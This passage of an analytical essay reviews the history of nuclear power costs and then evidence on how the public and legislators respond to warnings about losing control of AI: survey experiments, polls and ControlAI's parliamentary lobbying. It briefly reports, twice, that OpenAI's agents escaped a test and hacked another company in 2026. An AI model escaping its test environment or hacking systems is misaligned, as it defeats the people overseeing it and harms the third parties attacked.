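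Inflation also made it difficult for utilities to raise capital, and by the end of September 1974 they had postponed 70 reactors already on order, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Interest rates later rose to around 20 per cent, at about the time of the accident but for unrelated reasons. A 1978 law opened the market to independent power producers, whose investors had to bear cost overruns that utilities had previously passed on to customers.

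The industry had made its own problems worse. Companies built much larger reactors before they had learned from running the smaller ones, and sometimes began construction with only 10 per cent of the design complete. Resources for the Future's *High Costs, Lower Demand Plague US Nuclear Industry* counted more than sixty combinations of plant and reactor design, because seventeen engineering firms often drew up a new plan for each site. Builders and inspectors therefore had little chance to improve by repeating the same job.

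Construction costs rose accordingly. Analysts usually compare overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. Reactors begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity or less in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost about nine times as much, according to IFP, an American policy institute. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* separates the reactors by completion date. Among the 48 started in 1967 or later and finished before the Three Mile Island accident, costs had already risen by 190 per cent. Among the 51 finished afterwards, costs rose by a further 50 to 200 per cent.

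The accident did contribute to those later increases. Koomey and Hultman accept that the substantial new safety rules raised costs and delayed reactors under construction. One supplier interviewed for *Survival of the Nuclear Industry in the United States and Abroad*, a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, said he sold a valve for about $300 but had to charge $4,000 for the same valve with nuclear certification. Some of this spending was needed to make reactors safe, and earlier estimates had left it out.

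Fear may also have raised costs before 1979, since campaigners were already challenging reactors and regulators were tightening the rules. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists slow regulation and doubts about the acceptability of nuclear power alongside weak demand, difficult financing and construction problems. The order record therefore rules out the accident as the cause of the collapse, but not public opposition in general.

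### France and South Korea

France began a large reactor programme after the 1973 oil shock and kept building after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Its state-owned utility ordered long series of similar plants, which now supply about two-thirds of the country's electricity. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* shows that French costs also rose, but less than American costs. American reactors under construction in 1979 took up to 17 years to build, and the most expensive cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt. French builders also knew about Three Mile Island, so the accident alone can't explain the difference. But French opponents had fewer opportunities to delay plants through courts and local hearings, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from good management and how much from weak opposition.

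South Korea has done even better, building reactors steadily since the 1980s. They cost $2,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, compared with close to $10,000 for a recent reactor at Vogtle in Georgia, according to a comparison quoted by the policy scholar Roger Pielke. Some of the savings may have come from compromising safety. In 2012 and 2013, investigators found that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of Korean reactor parts.

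Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs from seven countries and concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that they had ignored problems with the French data and relied on overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. Leaving out interest matters most for slow projects. A utility that borrows at 10 per cent to spend $6 billion on a plant, in equal amounts at the start of each year, will owe about $8.1 billion if the work takes five years and $11.8 billion if it takes twelve. Including interest would probably make the American record look worse beside the Korean one, so the objection doesn't show that reactors must always become more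 expensive.

### What closing reactors cost Germany

Countries that gave up nuclear power often burned more coal instead. *What Are the Safest and Cleanest Sources of Energy?* (Hannah Ritchie, Our World in Data, 2020) estimates that coal causes about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly from air pollution, and nuclear power 0.03. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year. On these figures, a town of that size would lose about 25 people a year if all its power came from coal, and one person every 33 years if it came from reactors.

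The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, but it depends on how many cancers are attributed to low doses of radiation. Ritchie counts fewer than 500 deaths from Chernobyl. In a 2006 report for a Green member of the European Parliament, Ian Fairlie and David Sumner expected 30,000 to 60,000. Reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even 60,000 deaths would add 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, about one-fortieth of the rate for coal.

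Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government ordered the oldest of Germany's 17 reactors to shut down, and it soon decided to close the rest by 2022. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated the consequences in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a model on hourly data to predict how much each power station would have generated if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, largely because of some 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The version they published in 2022 gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion. In both versions, the cost far exceeded the benefit of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste.

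The Fukushima accident was only partly responsible for this. An earlier government had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel had extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident. Her reversal largely restored the old timetable. Supporters of the phase-out also argue that it strengthened political support for wind and solar power. If so, Germany might have built fewer wind farms if it had kept its reactors, and burned some of that coal anyway. Even so, the government closed working, profitable reactors mainly because of concern about harm, which American utilities had not done in the 1970s.

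### The case for caution

Deaths per terawatt-hour describe the accidents that have happened, and the worst ones may be too rare to have appeared yet. The world's reactors have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years without an accident that killed, say, 100,000 people. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for such cases: after *n* trials without an event, the highest rate that remains reasonably consistent with the record is about 3/*n*. With some 440 reactors running, that allows

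440 × 3/20,000 ≈ 0.066 accidents a year,

or one every 15 years. The record alone cannot rule out that frequency, although engineers have other reasons to think it much too high.

This uncertainty would not make nuclear power as deadly as coal. Reactors generate about 2,700 terawatt-hours a year. At coal's death rate, they would kill about 66,000 people a year, or a million every 15 years, so each of these hypothetical accidents would have to kill about a million people to match coal. The comparison is less decisive against wind and solar power, which have death rates about as low as nuclear power's and cannot cause a disaster on that scale.

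Deaths are also a poor measure of the harm a reactor accident does. Fukushima forced more than 150,000 people from their homes, and in 2016 the Japanese government put the cost at ¥21.5 trillion, then about $190 billion. During the crisis, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission prepared a worst-case scenario in which people up to 250 kilometres away, including in Tokyo, might have had to leave. Evacuating Tokyo for years would be a national catastrophe even if nobody died. The low death rate also comes from reactors operating under strict rules, so it is weak evidence that regulators could safely relax those rules.

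### The revival

The accident at Three Mile Island did not damage the plant's other reactor. According to Physics Today, that reactor restarted in 1985 and supplied electricity to more than 800,000 homes until its owner closed it in September 2019, with 15 years left on its licence. Cheap natural gas had made it unprofitable.

In September 2024 Constellation announced plans to restart the reactor, and Microsoft agreed to buy its output for 20 years to supply data centres. Google made a similar agreement in 2025 for the closed Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. In January 2026 Meta announced deals for up to 6.6 gigawatts from existing plants and new designs. American demand for electricity had hardly grown for more than a decade before data centres, many of them for AI, helped to raise it.

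The recent nuclear deals followed the rise in electricity demand, which suggests that fear was not the main obstacle. Gallup found that support for nuclear power among Americans rose from 44 per cent in 2016 to 61 per cent in 2025, but support had already been that high in 2010, when utilities were ordering few reactors. The deals concentrate on restarts, existing plants and designs that no American utility has yet run commercially. New large reactors are still expensive. The two at Vogtle, which entered service in 2023 and 2024, cost more than $30 billion and were about seven years late.

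Some countries have also reversed limits on nuclear power that came from fear. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and in January 2026 the company that ran the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first since the disaster. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023 and has reopened none. Its utilities have been dismantling them, so a government that wanted nuclear power back would have to pay for new ones.

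## AI warnings tested on the public

Opponents of nuclear power could remind people of Hiroshima, but those who warn about loss of control of AI have no comparable disaster to point to. Most people therefore first hear about the danger in a headline, a campaign message or a talk. Researchers have tested all three on the public since 2024. Most of these researchers measured what people believed immediately afterwards, and a few asked what people would do.

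### Headlines about catastrophe

Some critics argue that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All the participants were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

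Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the headlines about catastrophe changed the ratings. An asterisk marks the effects that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
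|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects existed, testing them all at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about three or four apparent discoveries (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

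The headlines made an AI catastrophe seem more plausible by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms didn't reliably fall. The only sign that the headlines distracted readers from those harms was a drop of 0.42 in their perceived impact, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not reappear in the third experiment. Participants in that experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, and about equally serious if they happened, regardless of what they had read.

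This only partly answers the critics, because some of them are worried about money and officials' time. A survey respondent can rate one danger higher without rating another lower, but a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on extinction has less time for biased hiring software.

Longer texts can change people's general opinion of AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms affects readers, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change anyone's views, they also gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, including a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. These readers' opinion of AI's effect on society fell. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if their opinion had changed than if it hadn't (a ratio called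 a Bayes factor).

The evidence was inconclusive on whether the same readers had become more worried about humans losing control. With only 97 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The readers also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, but the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which may explain some of the change.

### Messages ranked against one another

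*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known case against talking to the public about extinction. It tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. On average, messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

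The method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling of the four. A simple way to score a message is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown.

Each message in this survey appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18). A message that people picked as the most compelling 1,200 times and the least compelling 500 times would have scored (1,200 − 500) / 3,500, or 0.2.

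MaxDiff stops people from calling everything important, but it can only compare messages with each other. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average zero and some message always comes last. If all 18 messages made people twice as likely to sign a petition, the scores could be the same as if none of them had changed anyone's mind. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but their ranking shows only that Americans found those three messages less compelling than messages about jobs.

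The winning theme also may not produce the most action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen sentence could pull down its average a lot. The average for mental health was negative, but it rose to zero without a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. The survey also measured only first reactions. In memory experiments by Graeber and his colleagues, stories were no more persuasive than statistics at first, but they were more persuasive a day later.

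Trippenbach and his co-authors work for organisations that want the public to act on AI. He and Scala belong to the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit whose earlier report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), identified the five groups of people closest to civic action on AI. The other two work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They have a stake in finding a message that works, but they had no obvious reason to want warnings of extinction to come last, since they write that warnings of mortal danger first moved them to act.

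A randomised trial of 3,467 adults in Britain matched the American results at the bottom of the ranking but not the top. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* had proposed experiments in which people would read about different AI harms. In the British trial, extinction scored 14 on an index of willingness to act, jobs scored 58 and environmental harm scored 100. The jobs messages may therefore have done well in the American test partly because of the American economy, or because of the particular messages used and the alternatives they were tested against. By the end of the British trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

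### Fear of death as an explanation

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several reasons why people resist warnings of extinction. The main one comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their worldview. On this account, someone who hears that AI could kill everyone dismisses the message to protect herself from the thought.

In one of the theory's classic experiments, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues asked Americans in 1994 to write about either their own death or watching television. Those who wrote about death more strongly preferred an essay praising the United States to one criticising it. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants, and reported in *Many Labs 4* (2022) that they couldn't reproduce the result, with or without the original researchers' advice. Defenders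 of the theory replied that some of the laboratories had recruited fewer people than planned. Other experiments on reminders of death may be more reliable, but this failure makes the theory a weak basis for advice on how to talk about AI.

Even a reliable result would have been only loosely relevant, since preferring a patriotic essay differs from ignoring a warning. The MaxDiff ranking doesn't fit the explanation well either. Messages about children did well, although the subject reminded people in the focus groups of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after using AI chatbots. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind, yet they did better than those about existential risk.

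A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated existential harm as less likely than present harms, and anyone who believes that has a reason to find a message about jobs more compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite research showing that both experts and the public consider catastrophic AI risks improbable.

They also argue that people respond to dangers they can relate to their own lives, and that nobody can relate to an AI takeover. This is plausible for the messages about children, but it doesn't fit *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M.'s study of 16 worries about AI. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. In the study, 55 per cent of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4 per cent were more worried about themselves than about society. A danger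 doesn't have to be personal to worry people, although a personal one may still be more likely to make them act.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

A message in a survey lasts a few seconds, but in March 2026 about 180 people attended an hour-long event at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience had the last 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the event.

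The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies go ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which exaggerates the change. Participants chose between seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent, and Kestin and Soares recorded the midpoint, so the median could only stay the same or jump to another midpoint. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 participants, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

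| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers' estimates rose most. They had started at much the same level as everyone else's, so having more room to rise can't explain the difference. The fall among experts came from two people and could easily be chance.

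Before Soares spoke, an unusually high 93 per cent of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys that used the same sentence, 70 per cent of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for a similar estimate, without the condition about unimpeded companies, and their median answer was 5 per cent. The event also had no comparison group, and some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number just after hearing the case for one. Soares also co-wrote the paper that measured how persuasive he was.

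Anyone who can't bear to think about extinction probably stayed at home, so the event is a poor test of the theory about fear of death. But it counts against the stronger claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the subject. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about it, nine left more worried after listening to an hour of argument about everyone dying. An hour is much less than the 75 hours of testimony that the Cambridge review board heard on recombinant DNA, but it is far more than most voters will give to a question about AI.

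### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development. Over the preceding summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked another company, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic over the danger to humanity. Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI in the weeks after the leaders' call.

The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October. Large majorities saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems (73 per cent) and eliminate many jobs (65 per cent). Smaller majorities saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI (62 per cent) and that inequality would grow (54 per cent). Human extinction again came last, but 33 per cent still saw a high risk of it.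 Democrats were more likely to see this risk as high (40 per cent) than Republicans (24 per cent).

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two weeks earlier, found that 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The two results are compatible, because somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent can be very concerned about it without calling the risk high. Campaigners can therefore accurately cite the three-quarters of Americans who fear for human survival, and their opponents the two-thirds who don't see a high risk.

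People worried less about losing control of AI than about its misuse. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but more worried that people would use the models to do harm. Quinnipiac's respondents felt the same way. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a truck driver in Minnesota says his main worry is his job, and imagines self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He can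 also picture machines killing people, but for that he mentions *The Terminator* rather than anything from his work.

Support for slowing down also varied with the question. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In the poll, 55 per cent said a slowdown would be a good thing, 13 per cent said it would be a bad thing, and almost a third were unsure or didn't answer. When they had to choose, 73 per cent said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23 per cent said the opposite.

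The highest figure came from a poll about a bill, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported the result in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). The 68 per cent isn't comparable with the 55 per cent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, because one counts voters and the other all adults. Answers about a bill also depend heavily on how the question describes it and on whether people hear the case against it, as AI companies would make sure they did in a campaign over this one.

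### Whether concern has grown or fallen

Some campaigners say that public concern about loss of control almost halved in two years, from 67 to 36 per cent, while Trippenbach and colleagues say it has held steady at around 60 per cent. Both groups cite the same survey, which the Seismic Foundation carried out in June 2025 with about 2,000 people in each of five countries.

One survey can't show a trend, so each claim needs an earlier figure from somewhere else. Trippenbach and colleagues take theirs from a 2023 British government survey, which covered one country instead of five. The claim that concern halved also compares one round of questions in 2025 with an earlier figure. To measure a trend, pollsters must ask the same kind of people the same question at least twice. The fall from 67 to 36 is 31 points, but the autumn polls on extinction differed by 40 points within two weeks because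 pollsters asked about concern in one and high risk in the other. Neither claim is good evidence that concern about loss of control has changed or stayed the same.

Repeated questions about AI in general are more informative. In annual surveys by Gallup (2026) and Bentley University, the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who say AI does more harm than good was 30 per cent in 2023, 27 per cent in 2024, 36 per cent in 2025 and 47 per cent in 2026. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who say AI has a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, but with samples of about 1,300, that rise could be chance.

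Opinion about the pace of AI seems to have changed little during 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who hold that view at 63 per cent in February. YouGov (2026) put it at 71 per cent in May, and AP-NORC put it at 64 per cent in October. Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that the hacking incident and the industry's own warnings had no effect on opinion.

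But Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16 per cent did. Of those with an opinion, 75 per cent thought AI was moving too fast (63 out of 84). Almost nobody was undecided in the AP-NORC results, so comparing only people with an opinion would turn the one-point rise into a fall of about ten points. The polls therefore don't show whether the events of the summer changed people's minds about the pace of AI, only that most Americans already thought it was too fast before then.

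### Prompted concern and salience

All these polls named the danger before asking about it, so they measured belief, and perhaps only belief that people formed when asked. Surveys that measure salience have different results.

Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. Only 9 per cent mentioned AI, about as many as mentioned natural disasters. Far more named climate change (58 per cent), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42 per cent) and pandemics (37 per cent). Even this question prompted people by mentioning extinction. When the Seismic Foundation asked in 2025 about important problems in general, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

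People can also believe in a danger and rarely think about it. *Effective AI Outreach* cites an older American survey in which 22 per cent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, but 72 per cent worried about AI little or not at all in everyday life. Worrying every day about something you can't influence is no use, though the article treats these results as a puzzle. The truck driver in Minnesota said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

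People can believe there is a risk of extinction without wanting to make preventing it the top priority. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, who wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction from any cause. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to be higher before prevention became the top priority. Most people don't seem to set priorities by calculating expected losses, which would justify a great deal of spending at 5 per cent. If a campaign convinces them that there is a small chance of catastrophe, they may still give it lower priority than the cost of living.

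The Rethink Priorities and Seismic surveys took place before the incidents of 2026, and AI may well have become more salient since. Data centre construction is the part of AI that has become an election issue. In the ABC poll, 66 per cent opposed new data centres in the United States and 72 per cent opposed one in their own community, including 58 per cent of Republicans. A data centre is built in a specific place, so its neighbours can go to council meetings and vote against the people who approved it.

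## AI warnings taken to policymakers

Most politicians hear about AI from people who want something from them, often by email. Researchers can test such emails by sending each office a randomly chosen version and counting the responses. It is much harder to find out whether a message changed what a politician did.

### Emails and lobbying

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices on behalf of an AI think tank in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest only described the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and geopolitical competition and one about ethics. The competition story was about growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert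 Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition system. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone clicked on the story or fact sheet, registered for a webinar on AI policy, or attended it.

Compared with the plain description, expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent. These are relative increases, so the number of extra responses depends on how many offices responded to the plain email. Suppose 3 per cent did, and each type of email went to a third of the offices, or about 2,430. Then 73 offices would have responded to the plain email, 93 to expert information and 98 to stories. Stories would have attracted only 25 more offices than the plain email, and the five-office difference between stories and expert information could easily be chance. Schiff and Schiff also treat stories and expert information as equally effective.

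A click shows that someone, possibly an assistant, paid attention to the message, which is the earliest stage of transfer. It doesn't show that they believed the message or acted on it. The stories were also about an actual arrest and a rivalry that legislators already knew about, so the experiment can't show how they would react to an argument about extinction. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) reports a similar result from a later experiment, in which policymakers engaged more with research on substance use when the sender described their own experience of it.

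Results have been less encouraging when researchers measured what legislators did. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with real lobbyists in two state legislatures, which found no effect of lobbying on whether legislators cosponsored bills or posted about them on social media. The paper also describes an experiment by Christian Grose and colleagues in which lobbying of legislators' staff worked only if the lobbyist took them to dinner instead of meeting them in the capitol.

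Adam Zelizer had better results when he briefed legislators himself, in an experiment he describes in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He met about 75 members of a Southern state legislature and explained to each of them four bills chosen at random from a list of 16. Legislators were more likely to support the bills he had explained. Zelizer was working for a caucus of their fellow legislators, so they may have trusted him more than they would a lobbyist.

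### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) examined whether telling policymakers about research led them to act on it. They randomly invited about half of 1,818 Brazilian mayors going to a 2016 convention to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described trials in which such letters had increased payments, and gave the mayors a printed summary. Of the mayors invited, 37.9 per cent came.

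The researchers surveyed local officials 15 to 24 months later. In the group without invitations, 32 per cent of municipalities were sending reminder letters. Attending the session raised the probability of sending them by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so the invitations raised it by about 3.8 points, or roughly 33 more municipalities among the 881 invited.

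The mayors had unusually good reasons to act, because the letters were cheap, a mayor could order them without anyone else's agreement, and the session took place at the convention of an association they trusted. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that recommending the letters without presenting the research might have worked as well. In a separate experiment on programmes for young children, about a quarter of the officials did not change their estimates when they learned a study's results.

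Warnings about loss of control are hard for politicians to act on, because nobody can run a trial to measure how often AI escapes human control, and limiting AI development would be expensive. But the people who give these warnings can still ask for something specific.

### ControlAI

ControlAI is a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its staff contact members of the British Parliament and devolved legislatures, usually without an introduction, and offer a briefing on extinction risk. At the briefing they ask the lawmakers to sign a statement, and later they ask supporters to speak publicly, hold debates or propose laws.

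*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, reports that 125 lawmakers had signed on to ControlAI's campaign by 5 May 2026, after 16 months. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so roughly one MP in 14 had signed. About three staff members did most of the work. Among politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting, 48.5 per cent signed afterwards. That rate leaves out everyone who refused to meet, so it doesn't show how persuasive the briefing would be to Parliament as a whole.

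The latest count, in ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, is more than 125 supporters in Britain and more than 30 in Canada. The group has briefed over 400 lawmakers in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

lgonza compared the British campaign with others that had asked politicians for support. The annual rates in the table are simple averages.

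| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Supporters per year | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | Sign a statement on AI extinction risk and regulation |
| Zero Hour | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 45 | Back a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 1 year | 87 | Support a referendum on the European Union |
| The Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | Sign a parliamentary motion for a climate law |

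ControlAI recruited quickly for a small group with an unfamiliar subject. However, lgonza and a co-author, who recommend giving ControlAI more money, disclose that they belong to a community that works with it. The Big Ask also has stronger evidence of success than a count of signatures, since Parliament passed the climate law it campaigned for.

It isn't clear how much of the warning the signatories believe. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* first reports other people's views, saying that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then states directly that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI. A politician could sign because she expects a catastrophe, or because she thinks the government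 should keep its promises.

The group then drafted a bill to ban superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026 (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Bills like Sobel's rarely become law without the government's backing. Even so, 70 is a lot of support for a ban when only 93 Westminster politicians had signed the milder statement by May. The briefings can't be credited with all of that support, because OpenAI's agents had hacked another company in July. Politicians were already taking an interest by the end of that month, when Ahmed described Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, as leading the campaign in London (*Should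 AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026).

ControlAI mostly reached backbenchers, who can ask questions and propose amendments but don't run departments. AI companies and their allies met with ministers. Using government records, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with them about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. These meetings don't prove influence, but a minister who had heard the companies' case several times might never have heard the argument about extinction.

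### Officials who have not had the conversation

The head of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk, argued in July 2026 that many policymakers have never heard the case that AI is dangerous. He describes levels of belief that politicians pass through. Level 0 means only that a politician has discussed the danger with someone, and he estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums have not reached it. By his count, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 per cent, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He placed these discussions at level 0 or 1. Only about three members had reached level 3, and his examples are senators who had introduced bills.

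These are an advocate's own figures, and the growth rate can't be right for the whole period he describes. He says the number of members of Congress who had discussed these subjects rose from a handful in early 2023 and doubled about every 5.5 months. If "a handful" means five, reaching 40 takes three doublings, or one every 13 months over some 40 months. Doubling every 5.5 months would have produced more than 700 members in a Congress of 535. His count of legislators with serious proposals is also out of date, since Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI by early December in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

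CeSIA also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance. About 7 per cent raised concerns related to loss of control, but only around ten, or less than 1 per cent, discussed extinction or a permanent loss of human power. More than 200 called for "red lines", limits that AI developers must not cross. CeSIA searched for exact phrases, so it could have missed submissions that used other words.

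Some organisations worry about extinction but choose not to say so. CeSIA's head describes a joint submission by about ten groups, most of which had signed an earlier call for red lines. It named no specific danger, not even cyberattacks, because the groups feared that officials would stop reading if they disagreed with the example. He declined to sign it, although he had once removed the page about risks from his own organisation's website. Officials can't act on a danger that nobody mentions, but a group that offends them may not get a second meeting. CeSIA depends on funding for advocacy, so its head has an interest in concluding that more advocacy is needed.

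In his experience, even striking evidence often fails to persuade people. When Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, prompted new concern about hacking in 2026, the officials he met became more willing to discuss cyberattacks, though some asked whether the model was just hype. Most accepted the danger of cyberattacks but did not see it as evidence of loss of control. That was reasonable, because a model can be very good at finding security flaws and still do what its users ask. Someone who uses hacking to illustrate loss of control also has to explain why an AI might use that skill against its owners' wishes.

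### The British prime minister's warning

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its experts expected this to happen on the current course but remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also wrote that current safety techniques had serious limitations, and that nobody had reliable evidence they would work on much more capable systems.

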